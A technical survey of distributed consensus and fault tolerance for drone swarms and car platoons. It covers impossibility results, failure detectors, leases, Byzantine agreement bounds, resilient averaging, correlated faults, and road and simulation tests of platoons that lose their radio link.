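In the two generals problem both generals are alive and only the messenger is unreliable. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, studied a system in which every message arrives but an agent may stop. They proved that no protocol can guarantee that the agents reach a decision, under these assumptions:

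- The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, but a message may take any length of time.
- Agents have no synchronised clocks, so they cannot use timeouts, and they have no other way to detect that a peer has stopped.
- Agents follow fixed rules and make no random choices.
- At most one agent stops, without warning, and none sends false messages (the subject of the next section).
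- Each agent starts with the value 0 or 1. All agents that decide must choose the same value, and both outcomes must be possible. It is enough for one agent to decide eventually.

Under these assumptions, every protocol has at least one possible run in which no agent ever decides.

In the proof, a state is undecided if both outcomes are still possible. Some starting state must be undecided. Otherwise, changing the agents' starting values one at a time would at some point turn a state that leads to 0 into one that leads to 1, and the two states would differ in only one agent's value. If that agent stopped immediately, the others could not tell the states apart and would have to reach the same decision in both.

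The proof then shows that an undecided state can always stay undecided for longer. If it could not, a step by a single agent would have to settle the outcome. But if that agent fell silent then, the others would have to decide without knowing whether it had taken the step. So the network can always delay messages to avoid the deciding step, and it can do this forever while still delivering every message.

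The theorem rules out guaranteed agreement, but it does not show that agreement usually fails. Fischer and colleagues concluded that practical systems need more realistic assumptions about timing. They also gave a protocol that always reaches a decision if a majority of agents work and any failed agents stopped before it began. The difficulty is that an agent may stop while the protocol is running.

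### Failure detectors and timeouts

Cars and drones have clocks, so they can wait for a set time and then treat a silent peer as failed. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) calls a component that does this a failure detector. Each agent regularly sends a heartbeat, a short message that shows it is still running. If a peer's heartbeat does not arrive before the timeout, the agent adds the peer to a list of suspects. If the heartbeat arrives later, the agent removes the peer from the list and lengthens that peer's timeout.

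Such a detector can be wrong again and again, and different agents can suspect different peers. Chandra and Toueg proved that agents can still reach agreement if a majority of them keep working and the detector eventually meets two conditions:

- **Completeness:** for every agent that has stopped, some working agent suspects it permanently.
- **Accuracy:** there is at least one working agent that no working agent suspects.

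In practice, the conditions only have to hold long enough for the agents to decide. If the conditions fail, the agents may never decide, but they will not make conflicting decisions. Chandra and Toueg could therefore recommend timeouts close to the average delay. Isis, an earlier software toolkit, removed every suspected agent from the group. A false alarm would remove a working agent, so Isis used a timeout of more than 10 s.

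Neither approach suits a platoon. A timeout that grows after every false alarm may eventually be long enough to prevent them, but by then it may exceed the 0.3 s within which the follower has to brake.

Suppose a car sends a message every 0.1 s, or 36,000 an hour, and its follower switches to the fallback after k messages in a row fail to arrive. If each message is lost independently with probability p, the follower will switch unnecessarily about 36,000 × pᵏ × (1 − p) times an hour while the link still works.

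| Missing messages before the switch | Longest wait | Distance covered at 25 m/s | False alarms with 1% loss | False alarms with 10% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 2.5 m | 356 an hour | 3,240 an hour |
| 2 | 0.2 s | 5 m | 3.6 an hour | 324 an hour |
| 3 | 0.3 s | 7.5 m | 1 in 28 hours | 32 an hour |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 12.5 m | 1 in 32 years | 1 in 3 hours |

If 1 per cent of messages are lost, waiting for three missing messages in a row almost eliminates false alarms but uses up the whole margin. Waiting for two leaves 0.1 s for braking and causes a false alarm about every 17 minutes on one link, or about every two minutes across the nine links of a ten-car platoon. Trains run much further apart, so they can use longer radio timeouts.

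Each false alarm also makes a car start to open its gap, which can at first make a collision more severe.

Sending messages more often improves both figures. At 30 messages a second, three missing messages take only 0.1 s, and with 1 per cent loss a false alarm occurs about once every nine hours. Real links will do worse, because losses come in bursts and a burst covers more messages when they are closer together.

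### Acting during a partition

Once an agent has concluded that it is cut off, it has to choose whether to carry on. Gilbert and Lynch (2002), in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved what that choice costs. Their theorem concerns a piece of shared data that several nodes (computers in a network) can read and write, and it uses three terms:

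- **Consistency:** all reads and writes appear to happen one at a time, in a single order. A read that begins after a write has finished returns the written value or a later one.
- **Availability:** every request that reaches a working node eventually gets a response.
- **Partition tolerance:** the guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages between nodes.

The theorem is that no algorithm can guarantee all three. To prove it, Gilbert and Lynch divide the nodes into two groups and assume that every message between the groups is lost. A node in one group writes a new value, and availability requires the write to finish. A node in the other group then receives a request to read the value. It has to respond, but it has received only what it would have if nobody had written anything, so it returns the old value.

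The same proof works if the nodes have clocks that run at the same rate and messages either arrive within a known time or never arrive. Clocks allow a useful compromise, in which nodes return outdated data only when messages have been lost. Without clocks this compromise is impossible, because a node cannot distinguish a lost message from a slow one. Gilbert and Lynch also describe a system in which a central node resends each update until every other node has confirmed it, so the outdated data disappear within a fixed time after messages start to get through again.

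Suppose two groups of drones share a narrow corridor, and each group keeps its own copy of a record showing whether the corridor is free. The link between the groups fails while both copies list it as free. A drone from the first group then enters and marks the corridor as occupied, but the second group's copy still lists it as free. A drone in the second group can stay out until contact returns, or it can enter and risk a collision. In general, an agent cut off from some of the others either stops acting on matters it shares with them or risks conflicting with them. It can carry on with anything that concerns it alone, such as flying in airspace reserved for it.

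### Leases

A lease is a permission that expires unless its holder renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for file servers whose users keep local copies of files. While a user's computer holds a lease on a file, the server allows no changes to the file without that computer's approval. If the computer does not respond, the server waits for the lease to expire and then allows the change. By then the computer has stopped using its copy, because it could not renew the lease.

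A lease expires unless it is renewed, so a holder that loses its link eventually loses its authority too. The server can tell from the elapsed time that the holder has stopped, without receiving a message. This does not contradict the two generals result, because the two sides do not act at the same moment. The holder stops before the server acts, and that order is certain as long as their clocks are accurate enough.

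Suppose a drone has a 10 s lease on the corridor, and its clock may run up to 1 per cent slower or faster than the clock of the computer that granted the lease. The danger arises if the drone's clock runs slow. When the grantor's clock reaches 10 s, the drone's clock may show only 9.9 s, so the drone stays in the corridor for another 0.1 s. If the grantor gives the corridor to another drone immediately, both drones have permission during that time.

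To prevent this, the drone must leave by 9.9 s on its own clock. If its clock is 1 per cent fast, it leaves about 0.2 s earlier than necessary, which is harmless. If each clock can differ from true time by 1 per cent, the two clocks can differ from each other by about 2 per cent, so the drone must leave by 9.8 s.

The time the grant takes to arrive shortens the lease further. Gray and Cheriton give the usable term as

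usable term = granted term − message delay − allowance for clock error.

With a delay of 0.1 s and an allowance of 0.1 s, 9.8 s remain. A drone that does not know the delay can count from when it sent its request, which is always before the grant.

A shorter lease frees the corridor sooner if the holder fails, but the holder has to renew it more often. For Gray and Cheriton's file server, a 10 s lease was long enough to cut the traffic for checking copies to a tenth of what it would be without leases.

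### Fencing numbers

A lease also fails if its holder does not detect that it has expired. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a program that obtains a lease and then pauses while the system clears unused data from memory. If the pause outlasts the lease, the program may resume and change a file that another program is now using.

Fencing numbers protect the file in this situation. Each new lease comes with a higher number than the last, and the holder attaches its number to every request. The resource, such as a database, stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any request with a lower one. In an example from Hazelcast, a software platform for distributed data, one client receives number 1 and then pauses for so long that it loses its lease. Another client receives number 2 and sends a request with it. When the first client resumes and sends a request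 with number 1, the resource rejects it.

The documentation of etcd, a database that many systems use for coordination, recommends the same check because a lease depends on the clocks of both sides. The check protects the resource only after the resource has received the newer number, so a late request that arrives before then still succeeds.

Fencing therefore requires a resource that can block access. A database can reject a request and a charging station can withhold power, but a stretch of road or airspace cannot keep a vehicle out.

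### When stopping is not safe

These results assume that stopping is harmless. Gilbert and Lynch note that a system which ignores every request still counts as consistent. In Chandra and Toueg's algorithms, a faulty detector can prevent a decision but cannot cause a wrong one. Gray and Cheriton likewise count a delayed change to a file as reduced performance. This assumption is usually reasonable for a database, but it is false for a drone in flight or a car in a motorway lane.

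Before its lease expires, a vehicle must therefore reach a state that is safe without permission. If the drone needs 4 s to leave the corridor and must be out by 9.9 s, it has to start leaving at 5.9 s unless it has renewed the lease by then. It should not enter if too little time remains for the whole crossing.

Leases work less well for a platoon's short gap. With a 10 s lease, a follower would have to start widening its gap about one second after its last renewal, because reaching 25 m at a speed difference of 2 m/s takes almost nine seconds. The lease would protect it in the meantime only if the leader held off any hard braking until the lease expired. A file server can delay a change to a file in this way, but a car that meets an obstacle has to brake. Leases therefore suit permission to enter a space, such as a corridor or a junction, better than permission to stay close to another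 vehicle.

A lease system can also make a whole group fall back at once. If the computer that grants the leases fails, every lease expires within one term. Users of a file server would have to wait, but a swarm of drones would all have to leave their corridors within the same 10 s, without a shared record of where the others were going. This would be safe only if each drone already had an exit route that no other drone would use.

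## Theory of misbehaving peers: how many a group can tolerate

In the results so far, agents either worked correctly or fell silent. A misbehaving peer keeps sending messages and can send different ones to different neighbours. The cause can be as ordinary as outdated software, which one server at the trading firm Knight Capital was running in 2012.

If an agent stops, the others have less information, but what they have is still correct. False messages from an agent contradict the correct ones, so the others need enough correct messages to outvote them. *Synchronous Consensus for Dependent Process Failures* (Junqueira and Marzullo, 2003) gives limits on how many faulty agents a group can tolerate and still reach a common decision. The table applies these limits to a group of ten.

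| What can go wrong | Condition for n agents, f of them faulty | Faulty agents that a group of ten tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Agents stop, and messages arrive within a known time | f < n | 9 |
| Agents stop, delays are unpredictable, and the others use a failure detector | 2f < n | 4 |
| Agents send false messages without signatures | 3f < n | 3 |

### Why three agents cannot tolerate one

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) established the limit for false messages. It describes generals trying to follow a common plan although some of them are traitors. The same problem arises when a lead drone orders two followers, A and B, to climb or descend, and at most one of the three drones is faulty. The followers can compare the orders they received. All working followers must carry out the same order, and if the leader is working correctly, that must be the order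 it sent.

Suppose A received "climb", but B reports that it received "descend". B may be faulty and the leader may have ordered both to climb, in which case A must climb. Or the leader may be faulty and have sent each follower a different order. A cannot tell these cases apart, so it has to climb in both. By the same reasoning, B must descend whenever it receives "descend", whatever A reports. So if a faulty leader sends them different orders, the two working followers do opposite things.

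Larger groups face the same limit. Suppose some method let 3f agents tolerate f faulty ones. Three drones could then each simulate f of those agents. One faulty drone would corrupt only the f agents it simulates, so the method would still work and three drones would tolerate one faulty drone. Since that is impossible, a group needs at least 3f + 1 agents to tolerate f faulty ones. Lamport and colleagues showed that approximate agreement, such as generals attacking within ten minutes of each other, requires just as many.

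Four drones can tolerate one faulty drone. The leader sends its order to three followers, each follower tells the other two what it received, and each acts on the majority of the three values it has. If one follower is faulty, each of the other two has at least two copies of the true order. If the leader is faulty, all three followers work correctly, so they end up with the same three values and make the same choice, using an agreed default if there is no majority.

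Tolerating f faulty agents takes f + 1 rounds of this exchange, and no method can use fewer in the worst case. With rounds of 0.1 s, tolerating two faulty agents takes 0.3 s, the whole usable margin in the two-car example. The number of messages rises much faster. To agree on a single order, four agents tolerating one faulty agent send 9 messages, seven tolerating two send 156, and ten tolerating three send 3,609, although they can combine many of these.

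### What signed messages change

A digital signature is extra data that only the sender can produce but anyone can check. With signatures, B cannot claim to have received "descend" if the leader signed only "climb". If the leader signed both orders, A and B discover this when they compare messages, and both switch to the agreed default. Three drones are then enough to tolerate one faulty drone. The method of Lamport and colleagues works for any number f of faulty agents, though it still needs f + 1 rounds.

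A signature shows who sent a message but not whether the content is true. A drone with a broken satellite receiver will sign a wrong position, and the agreement method ensures only that all the others use the same wrong position. An old message's signature also stays valid, so agents must number their messages to stop a faulty peer from replaying them.

Signatures matter even more when links fail. Without them, a broken link between two working agents looks like a faulty agent, so it counts towards f. A group of four drones that has lost one link can therefore no longer tolerate a faulty drone. With signatures, messages cannot be forged by a broken link, and the working agents can still agree as long as they can reach one another through other working agents.

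After a partition, each part has to meet the bound on its own. Without signatures, ten agents can tolerate three faulty ones, but five can tolerate only one. If a group of ten splits in half and two faulty agents end up in the same half, that half is no longer guaranteed to agree, although the whole group could have tolerated both.

### Steering by the average

Agents that fly in formation often use a simpler method. In each round, every agent replaces its own value, such as its height or speed, with a weighted average of that value and its neighbours' values:

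xᵢ(t + 1) = Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xⱼ(t) is the value of agent j in round t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives it. The weights add up to 1. No agent needs a leader or a map of the network, and the values gradually converge.

Suppose five drones all hear one another and weight all values equally. Four are at heights of 10, 11, 11 and 12 m, and the fifth reports 100 m in every round. After one round, the four working drones all aim for the average, 28.8 m. In each later round they cover a fifth of the remaining distance to 100 m, so they reach 43 m after two rounds and 90 m after ten. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) points out that a single agent that never changes its value can pull all the others to any value it chooses.

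They analyse a rule that prevents this by trimming extreme values. Let F be the largest number of misbehaving neighbours that an agent has to tolerate. In each round, the agent does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It removes the F largest of the values that are strictly above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the smallest values below its own.
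3. It averages the remaining values with its own.

With F = 1, the first round goes as follows for the four working drones:

| Own height | Heights received | Heights removed | New height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 11, 11, 12, 100 m | 100 m | 11.0 m |
| 11 m (two drones) | 10, 11, 12, 100 m | 10 and 100 m | 11.3 m |
| 12 m | 10, 11, 11, 100 m | 10 and 100 m | 11.3 m |

A drone at 11 m is left with 11, 11 and 12 m, which average about 11.3 m, and the whole group settles at that height.

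A false value can survive the trimming only if the agent has removed F others that are at least as extreme. At most F neighbours misbehave, so at least one of the removed values came from a working agent. LeBlanc and colleagues use this to prove that working agents never leave the range of their starting values, in any network. However, the range itself must be safe, and an obstacle at 11.3 m would make this one dangerous.

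### Network robustness

Staying within the range does not guarantee agreement. Suppose eight drones are in two groups of four, one at 10 m and the other at 20 m. Each drone hears the three others in its own group and two in the other group. If F = 2, every drone removes the two values from the other group, and the groups stay 10 m apart forever, even though no drone is faulty.

LeBlanc and colleagues define the property this network lacks, r-robustness. An agent's neighbours are the agents whose messages it receives. A set of agents is r-reachable if at least one agent in it has at least r neighbours outside the set. A network is r-robust if, for every pair of nonempty sets with no agent in common, at least one of the two sets is r-reachable.

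A stricter version also counts how many agents have enough outside neighbours, because the only ones that do might be faulty. A network is (r, s)-robust if, for every pair of nonempty sets S₁ and S₂ with no agent in common, at least one of these conditions holds:

- Every agent in S₁ has at least r neighbours outside S₁.
- Every agent in S₂ has at least r neighbours outside S₂.
- S₁ and S₂ together contain at least s agents that each have at least r neighbours outside their own set.

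If at most F agents misbehave and each sends the same value to all its neighbours, trimming leads to agreement if and only if the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. If misbehaving agents can send different values to different neighbours, the condition is instead that the network of working agents alone is (F + 1)-robust. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues, 2022) presents a computer-checked proof of necessary and sufficient conditions for the trimming rule.

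The eight-drone network would have to be (3, 3)-robust to tolerate two misbehaving drones, and it is not, because no drone has three neighbours in the other group. With F = 1, each drone keeps one value from the other group, so the groups move to 12 and 18 m after one round and eventually meet. The network can therefore tolerate one misbehaving drone.

This network is well connected by the usual measure, because splitting it would require removing five drones. Methods that relay messages along several separate paths can therefore tolerate two misbehaving drones. Trimming uses only what each agent hears directly, so having many indirect paths does not help if no single agent hears enough of the other group. Yuan and Ishii (2022), in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, found that trimming works with fewer links if agents also relay values over several hops.

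The robustness of a network of n agents is at most n/2, rounded up, and reaches this limit when every agent hears every other. If the F faulty agents can send different values to different neighbours, the n − F working agents must form an (F + 1)-robust network. This requires n to be at least 3F + 1, the same bound that Lamport and colleagues found. If every neighbour receives the same value, 2F + 1 agents are enough, so a group of three drones that communicate by broadcast can tolerate one faulty member. But broadcasting does not guarantee this, because, as Lamport and colleagues warn, a faulty unit can send a borderline signal that some receivers read as 0 and others as 1.

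### Lost links use up the tolerance

If every agent in an (r, s)-robust network loses up to k incoming links, LeBlanc and colleagues guarantee only that the network is still (r − k, s)-robust. For example, a group of seven drones that all hear one another's broadcasts can tolerate three misbehaving members. The guaranteed number falls to two if each drone loses one incoming link, to one if each loses two, and to zero if each loses three.

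The drones would also have to lower F as they lose links, or trimming may stop them from agreeing. *Active Secure Neighbor Selection in Multi-Agent Systems with Byzantine Attacks* (2025) reports a simulation in which agents on a sparse network failed to agree under the trimming rule even without an attack.

Temporary link loss, such as packet loss, mainly slows agreement, whereas permanent link loss reduces the number of misbehaving peers that the group can tolerate. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that agents still reach agreement if the network becomes robust enough again at least once in every fixed number of rounds. They simulated 14 agents, one of them malicious, and removed about half the links in nine out of every ten rounds. The agents still agreed, but more slowly.

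Excluding a suspected peer also removes links. In an example from *Active Secure Neighbor Selection*, cutting off one misbehaving agent also separated two working agents from the rest. The paper's method restores agreement by building new links, which physical agents can do only if they are within range of one another. For networks that are not robust enough to guarantee full agreement, *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025) guarantees it for only some of the working followers, which leaves a form of mode disagreement.

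### What trimming costs

In the five-drone example, the rule discards the correct value of 10 m along with the false one. The group settles at 11.3 m, although the working drones' average is 11 m. If the faulty drone had reported 0 m, the group would have settled at 10.7 m, so a misbehaving agent can still shift the result within the range. According to *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022), no resilient algorithm can guarantee the exact average.

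Trimming also needs more links than plain averaging, which works if at least one agent's value can reach all the others through some chain of links. With trimming, every agent has to hear from at least 2F others, and even that may not be enough. Checking a network is laborious too, because the definition covers every pair of non-overlapping sets of agents, which means about 2.4 million pairs for 14 agents and 100 trillion for 30.

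Trimming slows agreement because each agent uses less information. In the eight-drone network, plain averaging brings the two groups from 10 m apart to within 0.1 m in five rounds, while trimming with F = 1 takes ten.

Positions are harder to handle because they have more than one coordinate. Suppose three working drones are at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). If they trim each coordinate separately, they are guaranteed only to stay inside the square with those corners. They could end up near (10, 10), well outside the triangle between them. *Reputation-Based Byzantine-Resilient Vector Consensus without Prespecified Fault Bounds* (2026) proposes a method for values with several coordinates that doesn't require setting a limit on the number of faulty agents in advance.

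*Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) found that one misbehaving agent was enough to break agreement among language-model agents. Researchers have since begun to use trimming for these agents too, as in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026).

### When agents share a fault

All these guarantees hold only if at most some number f of agents are faulty, and agents that run the same software can easily exceed that limit by failing at the same time. Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* that faults tend to cluster around software updates and newly discovered vulnerabilities, and that standard methods guarantee nothing once more than f agents fail.

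If each server fails independently with a probability of 1 per cent, a standard agreement protocol works correctly 99.94 per cent of the time with four servers, which tolerate one fault, and 99.997 per cent of the time with seven, which tolerate two. If a shared software defect also makes all the servers misbehave 0.1 per cent of the time, the total failure rate is about 0.16 per cent with four servers and 0.10 per cent with seven. Adding more servers cannot bring it below 0.1 per cent.

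Agents can also share only part of their weaknesses. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models the errors of a group of language models with

Zⱼ = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξⱼ.

Model j makes an error when Zⱼ falls below a threshold. Zⱼ combines a random factor U, common to all models, with a random factor ξⱼ, specific to model j, and ρ is the correlation between the Z values of any two models. Suppose each model is wrong 10 per cent of the time. In a very large group with independent errors, the share that is wrong stays close to 10 per cent. With ρ = 0.5, more than a third of the group is wrong at the same time in about 8 per cent of cases, which breaks the 3f + 1 bound. Adding more models does not prevent this.

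Trimming fails in the same way. If the drone at 12 m had the same fault as the fifth drone and also reported 100 m, a drone at 11 m would receive 10, 11, 100 and 100 m. With F = 1, it would remove 10 m and only one of the two false values, and its new height would be 40.7 m. If most of the group shared the fault, the correct values would be the extreme ones, and the rule would remove them.

The usual reply is to give the agents different designs. Junqueira and Marzullo calculate how much diversity this requires by replacing the single number f with a list of which agents may fail together. They define a core as a set of agents in which at least one is practically certain to keep working, where this stops being true if any agent is removed. Agreement without signatures is possible only if every way of dividing the agents into three groups leaves a complete core in at least one group.

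Suppose all agents that share a software design can fail together, but two designs never fail at the same time. A core then consists of two agents with different designs. A group with three designs can be divided by design into three parts, none of which contains a core. A hundred drones running three designs therefore cannot tolerate the failure of one design, whereas four drones with four designs can. In effect, the 3f + 1 bound applies to designs instead of agents.

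Four designs are enough only if they fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption with 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs were individually very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

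*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. In a million tests, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if their failures had been independent. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of all individual failures, and voting easily removes errors that only one program makes. Voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share. Many programs, for example, used the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

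Voting works somewhat better when the answers come from different models. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among three programs from different models achieved 44 per cent of the improvement expected if failures were independent, compared with 27 per cent for three programs from the same model. Varying the instructions made almost no difference. No combination did better than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found this for legal questions, where a majority vote of 15 models was right 84 per cent of the time and the best model 91 per cent.

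It is unclear whether better models will make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate models were, the more their errors coincided. But in the programming tests by Nogueira and colleagues, the stronger models had more distinctive failures.

A designer therefore has to measure how often different designs fail together, but this may be impossible for the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot show that designs fail independently at the very low failure rates such systems require, because joint failures would be too rare to observe in any practical test.

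## Tests of vehicle platoons that lose their radio link

In theory, a platoon with a short time gap stops being string stable when it loses its radio link. Ploeg and colleagues tested this on the road with three Toyota Prius cars at 60 km/h and a time gap of 0.6 s, which at that speed means a distance of 10 m plus the standstill distance. The leader slowed by 5 m/s, and they recorded the followers' speeds under CACC, degraded CACC (which estimates the acceleration of the car ahead from radar) and ACC.

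Only CACC was string stable, as expected, because only its calculated minimum time gap was below 0.6 s. In the other two modes, the followers slowed by more than the leader did, but this overshoot was far smaller in the degraded mode than under ACC. The radar estimate therefore helped even at half the time gap that the degraded mode needs for string stability.

The test shows how each mode behaves once it is running, but not how quickly cars would notice a lost link or what would happen while they widened their gaps. With only two followers, a disturbance has little chance to grow as it passes from car to car, and a drop of 5 m/s is much milder than an emergency stop.

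### The ACC in cars on sale

Production cars that lost their link would fall back to the manufacturer's own ACC. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two makes. Each car followed a lead car that changed speed in planned steps, and the tests covered more than 1,200 miles (1,900 km). The manufacturers do not publish their control software, so the researchers fitted a simple model to each car's behaviour:

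acceleration = k₁ × (gap − η − h × v) + k₂ × (speed of the car ahead − v)

Here v is the follower's speed, h is the time gap and η is the gap at standstill. k₁ sets how strongly the car corrects a spacing error, and k₂ sets how strongly it corrects a speed difference. The model also includes a sensor delay. By this method, all seven cars were string unstable at both their shortest and longest gap settings.

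They were not close to the limit. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, give a general condition for string stability. For this model, without the sensor delay, it becomes

k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2.

With the fitted values, the left side lies between 0.3 and 0.9. For the full-size sedan, it was 0.59 at the shortest setting, where h was 0.82 s. With the same k₁ and k₂, the car would need a time gap of about 2.5 s. At the longest setting, h rose to 2.05 s, but the car responded much less strongly, so the left side rose only to 0.74.

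At 25 m/s, the fitted values imply gaps of 25 to 33 m at the shortest settings and 49 to 63 m at the longest. In the two-car example, a 25 m gap was enough to prevent a collision, but a line of these cars would still amplify disturbances at twice that distance.

Gunter and colleagues confirmed the result with seven identical cars behind a computer-controlled leader. The leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph, and each car behind it braked more than the one in front. The last car slowed by 25 mph (11 m/s), fell below the minimum speed of its adaptive cruise control (ACC) and returned control to the driver. The drop in speed grew by about 23 per cent per car. At that rate, it would be six times as large at the back of a ten-car platoon. The fitted model had predicted a smaller drop, so it may understate the instability.

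One fallback can therefore trigger another in a platoon. The cars change from CACC to ACC, a disturbance grows, and a driver near the back has to take over just as the car is braking hardest. In the test, staff warned the drivers by radio before the leader changed speed, but drivers in a real platoon would have no such warning. Three of the seven models could use ACC down to a standstill, which avoids this handover but does not stop the disturbance from growing.

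Later test results are mostly similar. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) analysed runs with five cars in Sweden and ten in Hungary and also found that commercial ACC was string unstable. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a test in which seven cars drove almost 500 km on public roads. Groups of more than three or four cars became unstable enough to risk collision, and other drivers kept cutting in. In *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication* (2024), Donà, Mattas and colleagues warn that current cars may not even have platoon stability, a weaker property that requires only that a finite group settles after a disturbance.

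The effect of a longer time gap is less clear. Korbmacher and colleagues report that long settings promote string stability in the *openACC* data, whereas the seven American-market cars were unstable at every setting. String-unstable systems can still damp some disturbances. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found that a 2015 electric car's ACC was string unstable, but that moderately long lines of such cars could do this in simulation.

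Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the instability to manufacturers' preference for a smooth, comfortable ride, which makes the systems slow to respond. If so, carmakers could build a better fallback without new sensors, though the ride would be somewhat less comfortable.

The evidence is mixed on whether handing over to drivers is better. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* found that 87.5 per cent of its estimates for manual driving in the Swedish runs were string stable. But in a 2008 experiment, 22 human drivers on a circular track created a traffic jam without any obstacle.

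### Simulations of lost messages

Road tests have used few cars, so most evidence about long platoons with poor links comes from simulation. Razzaghpour, Shahram and colleagues (2021) simulated platoons of 5 to 25 vehicles that lost 0 to 60 per cent of their messages, in *Impact of Communication Loss on MPC based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*. The cars used model predictive control. At each step, a car predicted its motion over the next ten steps, chose the commands that would keep its errors smallest within set limits, and carried out only the first command.

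Every car sent ten messages a second to each car behind it. When a message was lost, the receiver treated the sender's speed as constant. One version of the platoon kept a time gap of 0.8 s and the other a fixed distance of 15 m. With 25 vehicles and 60 per cent of messages lost, the difference in speed between the fastest and slowest cars at each moment averaged 0.26 m/s with the time gap and 0.67 m/s with the fixed distance. Both versions still did better than adaptive cruise control (ACC).

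String-stability theory suggests that the time gap performed better because it lets the distance between cars vary with speed. The advantage did not come from keeping the cars further apart, since the leader drove at 10 to 20 m/s and a gap of 0.8 s therefore corresponds to 8 to 16 m.

These conditions were favourable. Messages were lost independently, so even at a 60 per cent loss rate a car missed five in a row from the same sender only about 8 per cent of the time, and it could still receive messages from other senders. The leader also changed speed gently, with acceleration of no more than 1 m/s² in the runs for which the study reports a limit. If a sender slows at that rate, assuming constant speed gives errors of 0.5 m/s in speed and about 0.1 m in position after half a second. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the errors are 4 m/s and 1 m.

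Chen and Cetinkaya studied braking. Besides the fixed pattern of losses described earlier, they simulated random message losses for ten vehicles at 30 m/s with a time gap of 0.6 s. The smallest distance between vehicles fell sharply once more than 70 per cent of messages were lost. When 82 per cent were lost, about a quarter of the runs ended in a collision or near-collision.

With better controller settings and 80 per cent loss, the smallest distance was typically more than 8 m, but a few of the 10,000 runs still ended in a collision. A study with only ten or a hundred runs could easily have missed these collisions.

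The braking was sudden but not strong. In one set of runs, the lead vehicle needed about 380 m to stop from 30.5 m/s, an average deceleration of only 1.2 m/s². The vehicles were also slow to respond, with a time constant of 1.5 s. The 70 per cent threshold therefore applies to this model and is not a safe limit for real platoons.

Chen and Cetinkaya also compared the two spacing rules in a gentler scenario with half the messages lost. Unlike Razzaghpour and colleagues, they found that a fixed distance did better, with larger minimum distances and greater fuel savings. However, a time gap brings cars closer together at low speed by design, so the minimum distance is not an entirely fair measure.

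### Switching modes in time

Hasan, Al Ahad and colleagues at Mälardalen University in Sweden studied what a platoon should do during short outages. In *A Fault-Tolerant Controller Manager for Platooning Simulation*, they simulated eight vehicles at 100 km/h while 50 other vehicles nearby used the same radio channel. The leader repeatedly sped up and slowed down, without emergency braking. With gaps of 5 m, the sixth vehicle hit the fifth after 58 s, and the two behind it also crashed. With gaps of 10 m, the last vehicle hit the one ahead after 95 s. Vehicles at the back were most at risk because they were furthest from the leader and lost more of its messages.

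The researchers then added software that checked each vehicle's links every 0.1 s and chose a mode by counting consecutive losses:

- After a few losses, the vehicle increased its gap by a quarter, in some cases after changing controller.
- If it lost contact with the leader, it changed to a controller that needs messages only from the vehicle ahead, with a gap of about 17 m.
- If it lost contact with the vehicle ahead, it changed to ACC, with a gap of about 28 m.

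This prevented both collisions, whether the software treated a link as poor after more than two losses or more than three. Waiting for that many losses would use up the whole 0.3 s margin in the two-car example, but here no vehicle was braking hard.

The vehicles also switched controllers often. The sixth vehicle moved back and forth between two as its link to the leader failed and recovered. A wider gap gives a vehicle more time to react but also weakens the radio signal. Abou Harfouch and colleagues could prove stability only if a vehicle stayed in each mode long enough on average, and the simulated software did not require this.

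In later work by the group, Hasan, Girs and Uhlemann's *Characterization of Transient Communication Outages into States to Enable Autonomous Fault Tolerance* makes the steps finer by sorting outages into states, so that the platoon can keep operating through short ones and still stop safely if it meets a hazard. Gorospe, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resilient CACC Systems for Automated Vehicles*, try to avoid changing mode at all. A vehicle that has received nothing from the leader or the vehicle ahead for a set time uses data from the nearest vehicles whose signals it can still receive. In some versions, a machine-learning model uses these data to predict the missing accelerations.

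In the study's simulations, this approach improved safety, string stability and fuel use compared with ordinary CACC, without extra messages. It suits the irregular losses the study examined, but it cannot help when a jammer or a failed radio cuts a vehicle off from all its neighbours.

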